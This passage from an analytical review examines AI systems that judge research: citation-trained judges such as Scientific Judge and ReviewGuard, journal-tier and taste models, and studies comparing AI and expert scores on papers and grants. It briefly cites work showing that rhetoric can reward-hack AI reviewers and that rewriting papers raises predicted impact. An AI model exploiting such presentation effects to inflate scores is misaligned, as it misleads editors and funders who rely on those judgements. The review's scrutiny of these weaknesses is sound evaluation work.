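Tong and colleagues trained a much larger citation judge, called Scientific Judge. They started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to the end of 2024, and paired papers from the same narrow subject category with similar dates. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30 per cent of its own count, so a pair with 100 and 75 citations would be excluded. This left 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them in physics.

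For each pair, a language model received the two titles, abstracts and publication dates and had to say which paper had the higher citation count. The prompt did not mention quality. The model then learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which it tries out answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. It worked as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same question, each with some reasoning and a final choice of A or B.
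2. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight answers are correct, each of those gets about +0.58 and each wrong one gets about −1.73.
4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

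The reward depends only on the final letter, so the model can use any reasoning that leads to the right choice. In one published example, it compares a new training algorithm for language models with a method for generating training data. After considering the dates, the topics and "citation momentum", it correctly picks the algorithm because algorithms stay in use longer than data methods in a fast-moving field. This is a sensible way to predict citations, but it doesn't assess whether either paper's experiments were sound, which would be hard to judge from an abstract anyway.

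### Results and the missing close calls

The main test had 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The model answered each question twice, with the papers in swapped order, and Tong and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent under this rule, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The largest Qwen3 model they trained, with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did as follows:

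| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Altmetric online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 81.6 per cent on the main test without this training. The trained judge's lead of eleven pairs in a thousand could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science papers (87.5 per cent against 83.5). The training brought a fairly small model level with a leading one. It worked better with more data and with larger models. In one model family, accuracy after training rose from 61.9 per cent for the smallest model to 81.5 per cent for the largest.

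These figures are much higher than Hoepner and colleagues' 60 to 67 per cent. Scientific Judge is a far more capable model with far more training data, but its test was also easier. In each pair in the main test, one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. This rule excludes a pair with 70 and 40 citations, as well as any pair in which both papers had fewer than 32.

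A calculation shows how much this kind of selection can matter. Suppose that a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with citations on a logarithmic scale, and that both follow bell curves. If two papers are *d* standard deviations apart in citations, the judge picks the more-cited one with probability

Φ(0.5d / √1.5).

The judge would be right 67 per cent of the time over all possible pairs of papers, close to what Hoepner and colleagues found for computational linguistics papers. It would be right 79 per cent of the time for papers two standard deviations apart, but only 54 per cent for papers a quarter of a standard deviation apart. The same judge could look good or nearly useless depending on which pairs are chosen.

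Leaving close calls out of a judge's training data makes sense, because a difference of three citations is mostly luck. But funding panels often have to make close calls. A judge with 83 per cent accuracy on clear-cut pairs may be good at finding papers that will be widely cited but little help in choosing between two solid proposals near the funding line. The selection also leaves out pairs in which both papers have few citations, and in small specialities these may be most of the comparisons that anyone needs.

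### New papers and unfamiliar fields

A language model may have read about a famous paper during its original training, and so could recall the paper's success instead of predicting it. The test on papers from 2025 addresses this by using 194 pairs from September to December, after the base model's release. Training raised accuracy on these pairs from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent. Since the model could not have read these papers, it must have learned something general about which papers attract citations.

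The forecast covered a short period, however. Tong and colleagues collected the citation counts for this test on 22 July 2026, when the oldest papers were about a year and a half old and the newest less than seven months. They acknowledge that counts this early miss delayed recognition, and suggest modelling how citations develop over time. The main training set includes older papers, and the problem is smaller for those because their citations had much longer to build up. It remains for recent papers, and a funder mostly needs judgements about research that is newer still.

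To test the judge on unfamiliar fields, Tong and colleagues trained a separate version on computer science alone. This training raised its accuracy from 79.9 to 83.3 per cent in mathematics and from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent in physics. These gains are less than half those from training on all fields (9.8 and 16.8 points), so some of what the judge learns applies across disciplines, but much of it does not. On the biology preprints, the gain of 5.6 points amounts to nine pairs out of 160, which is weak given that the pairs were easy, with a median gap of 134 citations.

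### What review scores and online attention add

Scientific Judge also succeeded at predicting ICLR review scores, which suggests it may have learned more than citation habits, because reviewers score a paper before most of its citations exist. But the test was easy. Tong and colleagues dropped papers whose reviewers disagreed strongly or were unsure, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of the rest by average score. The two papers in a pair differed by a median of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, roughly the gap between an 8 and a 2. Even the untrained model picked the higher-scored paper in 76.8 per cent of pairs.

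Altmetric, the source of the other test, counts mentions of research in news, social media, policy documents and patents. Its score measures attention rather than quality, as Tong and colleagues say. A judge that predicts citations, reviewers' opinions and online attention is detecting something common to all three. This could be merit, but it could also be a fashionable topic, a clear abstract or a bold claim, since each of these can attract reviewers, journalists and citing authors.

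Suppose an abstract reports a tenfold speed-up over the best existing method. The paper is likely to do well on all three measures, and predicting this is reasonable, because most such claims are probably at least roughly true. But the abstract would read the same if the authors had made a mistake in their timing code. A judge that receives only titles and abstracts can't tell the sound paper from the flawed one, however accurate it is on average. A test that separates merit from shared surface features would need papers that have one without the other, such as well-written papers with exciting claims that later failed to replicate. None of the tests of Scientific Judge uses such papers.

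### Controls for author, institution and topic

Tong and colleagues tested some of the simpler explanations. To control for author and institution, they built 541 pairs of papers, each pair from the same computer science faculty member, quarter of the year and subject category. To control for topic, they built 245 pairs of closely related papers, using a language model to measure how similar the abstracts were in meaning. Training improved accuracy on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. On the main test, the 30-billion-parameter model gained 13.0 points.

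The judge therefore isn't just learning to recognise well-known professors from their subject matter or to prefer machine learning to less-cited fields, which is good evidence against the crudest form of the surface-feature argument. The controls leave some room for subtler forms. Two papers from the same professor can have different co-authors, and one may come from a collaboration with a large company that promotes its work. Two papers with similar abstracts can differ in whether they use a newly popular method. Neither control holds the quality of the writing or the boldness of the claims constant.

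### SciImpact and APRES

Zhu and colleagues tested a wider range of predictions with SciImpact, which contains 215,928 pairs from 19 fields and covers seven kinds of impact. Its citation pairs use papers published between 2001 and 2020 and count citations up to mid-2025, so every paper had more than four years to attract them. Both papers in a pair needed at least ten citations, and one needed at least twice as many as the other. This rule again removes pairs with similar counts, but it allows a pair with 20 and 10 citations, which the main Scientific Judge test would exclude.

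Some of the award pairs match a Nobel Prize-winning paper with another paper by the same scientist, so the author's fame can't give the answer away. But language models were almost certainly trained on many articles and textbooks about the winning work, so choosing it may require only memory.

Zhu and colleagues tested eleven language models and found that their accuracy varied widely across fields and kinds of impact. They then trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on examples of all seven kinds of impact. On average, it outperformed both a 30-billion-parameter model without this training and o4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model from 2025. As in the Scientific Judge results, general ability was only part of the skill, and a modest amount of training on past outcomes supplied much of the rest.

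*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more transparent approach. One language model proposes a list of assessment criteria, and another scores every paper on each criterion. A statistical model then uses these scores to predict how many citations a paper will have twelve months after publication. It predicts Semantic Scholar's count of "influential" citations, which is meant to leave out passing mentions. The system keeps the best list, revises it and tries again, up to 200 times. The data came from 26,707 submissions to ICLR and NeurIPS.

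The best version missed the true count by 1.92 citations on average, compared with 2.65 for the best method without a search and nearly 5 for a prediction based on human review scores. But the average paper in the dataset had only 2.07 influential citations. If the test papers were typical, predicting zero for every paper would have given an average error of 2.07, almost as low as the best version's. Zhao and colleagues also report an error of 5.3 for predicting the average every time. Citation counts can't be negative, so that error can be at most twice the average, or about 4.1. The test papers must therefore have had more citations than the rest, or the figures use different counts. Until this discrepancy is explained, it is hard to say how well the predictor works.

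The search also doesn't test whether a criterion is a good reason to value a paper. The system would keep a criterion such as "studies a popular kind of model" if it improved the forecast. But people can read the final list and object to such criteria, which they can't easily do with the billions of numbers inside Scientific Judge. Zhao and colleagues then used the criteria to guide automatic rewriting of papers. The predicted impact rose even though the system was instructed not to change the results, so the predictor evidently responds to presentation as well as content.

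### A review score made from citations

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, present their system as an alternative to AI reviewers that copy human ones. They first trained a language model on conference reviews so that it learned to write and score in the usual style, and then used reinforcement learning to move its ratings towards later citations. The target rating was the paper's citation count divided by five, up to a maximum of 10, and the reward was

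10 − 1.8 × |rating − target|,

with a bonus of 4 for giving at least a 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations. Under this rule a paper with 50 citations deserves a perfect 10 and a paper with 15 deserves a 3. If the model gave the second paper an 8, its reward would fall from 10 to 1.

The training did not adjust citations for field, so training on an excellent paper in a small speciality would lead the model to give similar papers low ratings. The output looks like a peer review, with strengths, weaknesses and an overall rating, but the model is trained to make that rating predict citations. An editor who didn't know this could easily mistake the rating for an opinion on the quality of the work.

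Rasool and colleagues tested ReviewGuard on papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. Among the 1,000 most-cited of these papers, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the original reviewers' ratings. For example, ICLR rejected a paper on MMBench, a test for models that handle both images and text. Human reviewers gave the paper an average rating of 5.25, while ReviewGuard gave it 7.70. The paper later received 1,618 citations.

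The headline figures may be unreliable. The human ratings averaged 5.3 for the most-cited hundred papers and 5.1 for the least-cited hundred, with no steady trend in between, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.492. ReviewGuard's own correlation was only 0.461 in the data used to tune it. The paper also defines high-impact papers as the top 12 per cent of 2,365, all with at least 120 citations. More than 280 papers would then have at least 120 citations each, but the second most-cited hundred averaged only 46.7.

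### Judges trained on journals and on individual researchers

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reject citations as a training signal because they are delayed and influenced by journal prestige and author networks. Their models learn from editors' decisions instead. Experts sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, and the models predicted a paper's tier from a short "research pitch" that contained the question and theoretical framing but no methods, results or names.

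Guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy. The most accurate trained model in each field ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. In management, Gong and colleagues also gave the task to 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Their majority vote was right 41.6 per cent of the time, excluding ties, compared with 59.2 per cent for the best model.

This doesn't mean the model has better judgement than the editors. Editors normally see a paper's methods and results, and its place in a top journal often depends on them. The model had also learned from 4,479 labelled examples in management. Journals have favourite topics and ways of framing a question, so it may partly have learned what kind of article each tier prints. Gong and colleagues reply that surface cues don't give the answer away, because untrained models do little better than chance.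 But an untrained model hasn't learned which cues go with which tier, and the training would teach it that.

Gong and colleagues ran a more informative check by shortening the pitches to brief statements of the idea. A small model's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent, so most of its skill depended on the original wording. A larger model's accuracy fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent, which suggests that it had learned more about the ideas themselves. On the other seven fields, the larger model's average accuracy was 37.9 per cent, so what it had learned was mostly specific to management. One would expect this whether the model had learned genuine disciplinary standards or the habits of particular journals.

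Journal tiers are not fully independent of citations either. In seven of the eight fields, Gong and colleagues checked the experts' tiers against citation metrics and established journal rankings. They call the tiers a proxy rather than a measure of objective merit, and warn that a model trained on them may inherit a bias toward incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

Other developers have abandoned a single standard. For *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked two PhD researchers and three AI models to rate the same 2,000 research ideas, then trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings. The models trained on a researcher's own ratings ordered pairs of ideas as that researcher had 77 and 80 per cent of the time. Models trained on the other researcher's ratings did so about 75 per cent of the time, and those trained on AI ratings 46 to 67 per cent. Two people is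 a small sample, but the result is a reason to be wary of using AI ratings as a cheap replacement for human ones when training a judge.

The two researchers in that study had similar tastes, but researchers can also disagree. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, collected seven quantum algorithms researchers' choices between pairs of proposals and found that some preferred opposite proposals in the same pair. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty and generality, and learns how much weight each researcher gives them. Suppose proposal A scores two points higher than proposal B on novelty, two points lower on generality, and the same on the other criteria. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 0.7 and generality 0.3 will favour A by 0.8 points, while one with the opposite weights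 will favour B by the same margin.

Both researchers may be competent and unprejudiced, so more data would not remove their disagreement. Citation counts favor the more common preference. If three-quarters of a field prefers novelty, novel papers will tend to get more citations, and a judge trained on citations will learn the majority's weights as if they were the standard for everyone.

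## How well AI scores agree with expert judgement

Most of the AI judges in the last section learned from past outcomes such as citations. Researchers have also tested ordinary language models without this training. Some studies test whether the AI writes useful reviews, and others test whether its scores put papers or proposals in the right order. There is now strong evidence that AI writes useful reviews but much weaker evidence that it ranks work correctly, though people often merge the two findings.

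An AI could easily be good at finding a paper's faults and poor at judging how serious they are. Almost every paper has faults, and a reviewer who lists eight real ones has helped the author. But an editor choosing between two papers needs to know which faults are serious.

### Whether AI writes useful reviews

The best case for AI comes from King and Worthington, who compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on anonymous drafts before journal submission. The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent rated their review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one it had the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and in the other it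 had a specially written prompt and web search.

GPT-5.5, a model from the rival company OpenAI, then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 ranked it higher both times. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 per cent of pairs, overall and in every area they examined, such as methods and framing. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources.

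An AI judge may favour AI reviews because of their style. To test this, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) notes that they also kept it among reviews of similar length. Three former journal editors also compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing that AI had written one in each pair, and picked the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The 30 judgements are not independent, because the editors all judged the same ten pairs. But only four votes went the other way, so the AI review must have won the majority in at least eight pairs. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce eight or more wins about one time in eighteen. The editors' votes support the AI judge's verdict but would be weak evidence on their own.

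*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several criticisms of the design: a language model generated the list of areas for comparison, nearly all the papers were quantitative, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. The first criticism doesn't affect the overall ranking, because GPT-5.5 made that ranking from the two reviews without the list. The scarcity of qualitative papers is a better reason for caution, because the result may not apply to history or anthropology. Erz doesn't dispute that language models are excellent at reviewing papers, and has used them for friendly reviews for years.

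A more important limit for funding and publication is that the study can't show whether the AI would have picked out the best of the 124 papers. This is because rapidPeer asks reviewers to help the author revise, and tells them not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal or meets a specific standard. King and Worthington also did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice produced better papers.

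The AAAI-26 pilot tested AI reviews under ordinary conference conditions. Its organisers received 5,834 responses to an optional survey of authors, reviewers and committee members. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. They knew which reviews were written by AI, and authors may have been more generous to a review that gave their paper no rating.

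*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that one of the system's weaknesses is difficulty prioritising issues by significance. This is a minor nuisance for authors, who can skip the trivial comments, but it would be a major fault in an AI judge, because a score has to reflect how much each problem matters.

Two other comparisons of reviews reached opposite results. For 119 manuscripts at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know the source of each review rated Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviewers on five of seven criteria. Both findings could be correct, since one study compared the content of the reviews and the other asked editors how good the reviews were. The studies also used different models.

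Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a harder test, comparing AI with the best of each paper's human reviewers. They report that GPT-5.2's full review matched or exceeded the top-rated human review on 48.6 per cent of papers. This is a good result for the AI, since an editor can't know in advance which reviewer will be the best, but it is well short of King and Worthington's result, in which the AI won almost every time.

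### Scores for grant applications

The British grant study by Yusuf and six colleagues, led by Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield, directly tested how closely AI rankings of proposals matched those of experts. Reviewers had scored each proposal from 1 to 6, and panel members later scored the shortlisted ones from 0 to 10. Scores from the best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score and 0.17 with the panel's.

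The table shows how well pairs of individual judges agreed in each of the four funding calls. The AI score is the average of Gemma's ten runs.

| Call | Proposals | Two reviewers | AI and a reviewer | Two panel members | AI and a panel member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering 1 | 524 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Engineering 2 | 709 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Social science 1 | 282 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
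| Social science 2 | 752 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Mean | | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

In every call, the AI score agreed with a reviewer somewhat less well than another reviewer did. The AI score's correlation with the reviewers' average (0.26) was higher than the correlation between two reviewers (0.24), but an average is easier to agree with because it contains less noise than a single score.

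We can estimate how much the reviewers' noise holds the AI's figure down. Suppose each proposal has three reviewers, and any two of them correlate at *r* = 0.24. Even a judge that knew exactly what an unlimited number of reviewers would think on average would have a correlation with these three reviewers' average of only

√(3*r* / (1 + 2*r*)) = √(0.72 / 1.48) ≈ 0.70.

The AI's correlation with the opinion that reviewers share is about 0.37 (0.26 divided by 0.70), compared with 0.49 for a single human reviewer (the square root of 0.24). The AI is therefore somewhat worse than one reviewer, and both are far from reliable.

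The models received only the sections on the project's vision and approach, while the reviewers could also judge the team and the budget. Yusuf therefore considers the correlations conservative.

The gap is larger at the panel stage. Panel members read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which accounts for part of their agreement with one another. They also scored only proposals that had survived the first round, and differences among these are harder for an outsider to detect. The panel members still agreed well with one another over this narrow range, while the AI barely agreed with them. This fits the pattern in human review, where scores separate weak work from strong much better than they rank the strong work.

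The AI's scores also varied too little to use at face value. In one engineering call, reviewers gave an average of 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.82. Gemma's average was 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so most of its scores were between 4.4 and 5. A rule like "reject anything below 4" would have removed hardly any proposals. A funder can still use such scores to rank applications, but which ones get through then depends on small differences in score.

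In a smaller study of much older proposals, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) gave several medium-sized models 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The mean rank correlation with expert scores was 0.22. The best result was 0.33, again from Gemma 3 27B, which was 56 per cent of the correlation between the human reviewers. Gemma reached it with only the title and summary. Yusuf reports that its correlation fell to 0.24 when it read the full proposal, so its agreement with the experts evidently didn't come from a close reading of the methods.

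In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used the same Swedish applications to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive the same scores. An AI judge that agreed perfectly with those reviewers would have reproduced their bias. Sandström and Thelwall removed personal information from the texts, so some of the disagreement between the AI and the experts could be because the AI's scores were less biased. The data aren't sufficient to tell how much, because the experts also scored the applicant's competence, which the models could only infer from the proposal.

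Results vary much more for proposals to use physics equipment, a specialised kind of application. Yusuf cites a study in which correlations between AI and expert scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the year and the tool.

### What an AI cut would remove

The earlier estimate for CRANE was that rejecting the lower half of the field by a score with a correlation of 0.26 would remove about three in ten of the best proposals. If scores and merit both follow bell curves, the calculation works as follows:

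1. Measure merit and score in standard deviations from their averages. A proposal with merit *m* has an expected score of 0.26*m*, and its actual score varies around that with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.26²), or 0.966.
2. The proposal falls in the lower half if its score is below zero. The probability of this is Φ(−0.26*m* / 0.966), the share of a standard bell curve below that point.
3. The top tenth of proposals have an average merit of 1.755. Putting this in for *m* gives Φ(−0.47), or about 32 per cent. Averaging the probability over the whole top tenth gives almost the same answer.

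The weak point of this calculation is the 0.26, which measures the AI's agreement with the average of a few reviewers, not with merit. If merit were the opinion that all reviewers share, the AI's correlation with it would be the 0.38 estimated above, and the cut would remove fewer good proposals. If reviewers share a bias that the AI has also picked up, its correlation with merit could be lower than its correlation with their opinion. The table shows how the loss depends on the correlation.

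| Basis for removing the lower half | Correlation with merit | Share of the top tenth removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 50% |
| AI score, taking reviewers' average as merit | 0.26 | 32% |
| AI score, after allowing for reviewers' noise | 0.38 | 24% |
| One human reviewer, on the same basis | 0.49 | 17% |
| A much better judge | 0.70 | 5% |

On these assumptions, a funder that let one human reviewer discard half the proposals would also lose about one in six of the best ones. Anyone who objects to an AI cut therefore has to argue that it loses more of the best proposals than the alternative the funder can afford, or that it loses the same kinds of research every time.

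A smaller cut would discard much less of the top tenth. With a correlation of 0.26, removing only the lowest fifth would discard about 9 per cent of it, compared with 20 per cent if the cut were random. The "la Caixa" Foundation's system flags close to a fifth for a human check.

### Scores for published articles

Researchers have tested AI scores on far more published articles than grant applications, because the texts are easier to obtain. *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) covers 107,212 articles from Britain's 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise in which experts score university research for originality, significance and rigour. ChatGPT 4o scored each article five times from its title and abstract. Its average scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with expert scores, compared with 0.22 for the citation rates available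 at the time. The AI scores correlated more strongly with expert scores than these early citation rates did in 26 of 34 fields, and more strongly than citation rates measured several years later in 21.

However, the organisers had destroyed the scores for individual articles, so the comparison used the average score of the department that submitted each article. This is a strange target, because it gives a brilliant paper and a dull one from the same department the same label. A model could do well by recognising work from leading universities, even if it couldn't tell their good papers from their bad ones. The departmental results are also public, and Thelwall acknowledges that ChatGPT may have used information about them. The study is good evidence that AI scores can compete with citation counts in large-scale comparisons, but it provides little evidence about how well they work for choosing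 between two papers.

*Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models against expert judgements of individual articles from H1 Connect, a service on which biomedical researchers recommend published papers. In one task, the models had to separate articles with at least three expert recommendations from articles in the same journal issues with none. Their accuracy was above 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. In a harder task, each article had one recommendation, and the models had to predict whether the expert had called it good, very good or excellent. Their accuracy fell below 50 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

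A single expert's choice between "good" and "very good" depends partly on mood, so no judge could have predicted it perfectly. The easy task also leaves out articles with one or two recommendations, just as tests of citation judges leave out close calls. Because the articles had been in print for years, the training data for some of the models probably included discussion of the successful ones. In both tasks, the models received only titles and abstracts.

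### Scores for conference papers

Conferences are the best source of evidence for unpublished or very recent work. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) compared the scores of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with reviewers' scores from OpenReview. Five models scored 26,391 papers from only the title, keywords and abstract, and the highest correlation with reviewers' scores was about 0.15. The papers came from venues with different standards, which lowers the correlation.

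Akella and colleagues then gave nine models the full text. The models' average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of ten, about three to five points above the human averages. The models were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that reviewers had rated 3 or less, but by about one point or less on papers rated 7 or more. A program that gave every paper an 8 would show the same pattern, so the smaller errors don't show that the models were better at judging good papers. An editor who used the raw scores to screen out weak papers would let most of them through.

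Comparing papers in pairs avoids this problem. In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini make more than 100,000 comparisons between randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2024, and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into a ranking. They then selected the top-ranked of the 7,158 papers, taking as many as the conference had accepted. These averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for the papers the conference accepted and 8.6 for a random selection. When the same model rated papers one at a time, most of its ratings were 6 or 7, and the papers selected this way averaged only 11.4 citations.

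The AI ranking chose 41 per cent of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Zhang and colleagues describe this as roughly on par with the 48 per cent overlap between the two NeurIPS committees in 2021. But random selection would have produced an overlap of 31 per cent at ICLR and only about 23 per cent at NeurIPS, because those are the shares of submissions each conference accepted. If the underlying scores follow bell curves, the correlation was about 0.24 between the AI and ICLR, and about 0.55 between the two NeurIPS committees. The AI therefore disagreed with the reviewers far more than a second committee would have.

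Despite this disagreement, the AI picked papers with just as many citations. It may have found good work that the reviewers missed, or it may have favoured the kind of work that attracts citations. Popular research areas don't fully explain this, since the average was still 19.0 citations when Zhang and colleagues made the AI accept the same share of each area's papers as the conference did. Without that restriction, it accepted only 12 per cent of papers on learning theory, while human reviewers accepted 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model struggled with the mathematics. If so, a stronger model might not repeat the error.

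### Predicting acceptance at ICLR 2026

Baumann and colleagues used a different measure to compare human and AI scores at ICLR 2026. They calculated how well each predicted the conference's decisions, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and scoring every accepted paper above every rejected one gives 1.

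Suppose three accepted papers scored 8, 6 and 5, and two rejected papers scored 6 and 3. There are six ways to pair an accepted paper with a rejected one. The accepted paper scores higher in four pairs, ties in one, and scores lower in one (5 against 6). Counting the tie as half, the AUC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

Among 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI review, the average human score predicted the conference's decisions with an AUC of 0.822, and the average AI score with an AUC of 0.710. Baumann and colleagues conclude that human ratings are more informative. But the conference used the human scores to make those decisions, and this alone can produce a high AUC.

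If four reviewers picked their scores at random from a bell curve and a conference accepted the 30 per cent of papers with the highest averages, one reviewer's scores would predict acceptance with an AUC of about 0.74. The average of the other three would predict it with an AUC above 0.9, even though none of the four reviewers' scores would contain any information about the papers.

The AI scores at ICLR had some of this advantage too, because they came from submitted reviews that the committee saw and that Pangram's detector flagged as fully AI-generated. But the detector flagged only 21 per cent of all reviews, and a typical paper had more human reviews than AI ones. The human average therefore carried more weight in the decision and was less noisy. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC was 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores, which closes more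 than half of the gap. Committee members may also have discounted reviews that looked AI-generated, which would lower the AI figure however good the scores were.

A smaller test by Baumann and colleagues avoids the circularity. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers afresh, so these scores played no part in any decision. The correlation between an AI score and an individual human score was 0.15, and between two human reviewers of the same papers it was 0.14. Baumann and colleagues, who argue against automating peer review, present 0.15 as weak agreement. It is weak, but on this small sample the AI agreed with a human reviewer about as well as another human did.

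### Which models the studies tested

The contrast between excellent reviews and mediocre scores partly reflects the age of the models used. King and Worthington used leading models from 2026 to write and compare reviews. The grant studies used Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 32B and other models of moderate size, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and the study of British articles used ChatGPT 4o and its smaller version. These older models are all well behind the best models of late 2026, so the low correlations shouldn't be read as a limit on what AI can do.

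How much a stronger model would help is less clear. In the British grant study, the smallest version of Gemma did much worse than the largest, but two models designed for step-by-step reasoning also did worse than Gemma 3 27B. Wu and colleagues likewise found no general advantage for reasoning models, although GPT-5 did consistently well on both of their tasks. Akella and colleagues found a correlation of almost zero for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two largest models in their abstract-only test. Noise in the expert scores also makes improvement harder to detect. In the British grant data, even a model that predicted the reviewers' shared opinion perfectly could reach a correlation of only about 0.70 with their scores.

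Funders may have to keep using smaller models because applications are confidential. UKRI required Yusuf and colleagues to use models that could run inside a secure system it controlled, with no internet connection. A funder with the same rule can't send its proposals to the latest commercial model, so its results may be closer to Gemma's than to those of the systems that write the best reviews.

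## What AI scores respond to besides scientific content

An AI judge can agree with experts without assessing the science. If good papers tend to be well written, a judge that looks only at the writing will still rank many of them correctly. Testing whether AI judges do this requires a precise definition of a surface feature.

Take a finished paper and keep its question, methods, data, results and reasoning exactly as they are. Whatever can still change is surface: the author's name, the university, the vocabulary, how boldly the abstract presents the findings. If *c* stands for the scientific content and *x* for the surface, the judge's score is a function S(c, x), and the judge relies on the surface when

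S(c, x₁) ≠ S(c, x₂)

for the same content, by more than the score varies from one run to the next. What counts as surface depends on the decision. An author's track record is surface when a journal judges a finished paper, but a funder has good reason to consider it, because somebody has to carry out the project.

Correlation with expert scores can't reveal this kind of reliance. Suppose that polish has a correlation of 0.5 with merit, that expert scores have a correlation of 0.7 with merit, and that the experts ignore polish itself. A judge that measured only polish would correlate with the experts at 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, which is higher than the 0.26 Yusuf found for the best model on British grant applications. A judge that measured merit with a lot of noise could also reach 0.35. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* that comparing existing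 papers doesn't help either, because stronger papers often have more polished and confident presentation.

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of surface features and scientific content on a score. Changing only a paper's surface features should not change its score, and damaging only the science should lower it. A judge has to pass both tests, because a program that gave every paper a 7 would pass the first and fail the second.

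### Names and universities

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, ran the first kind of test on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They took ten articles from a leading general science journal and replaced the real authors with invented ones, who worked at Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less famous public universities in the same states. With 40 names and 50 repeats of every combination, the experiment produced 402,500 responses.

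Papers listing one of the less famous universities received quality scores about 1 per cent lower when the model acted as editor and 0.6 per cent lower when it acted as reviewer, a difference of at most one point on a 100-point scale. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent, a barely statistically significant increase. Gender and race made almost no difference on average, although women did worse relative to men at the less famous universities than at the famous ones. All ten articles had passed peer review at a selective journal, so few were near the point of rejection, where a small penalty matters most.

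A 1 per cent penalty can also matter more than it sounds when scores are bunched together. In one British engineering call, Gemma's scores averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so a 1 per cent penalty would equal 0.16 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve and a funder takes the top tenth, equally good applicants with this penalty would have a 7.4 per cent chance of success instead of 10 per cent. Nobody has measured such a bias in Gemma, so this is only an illustration.

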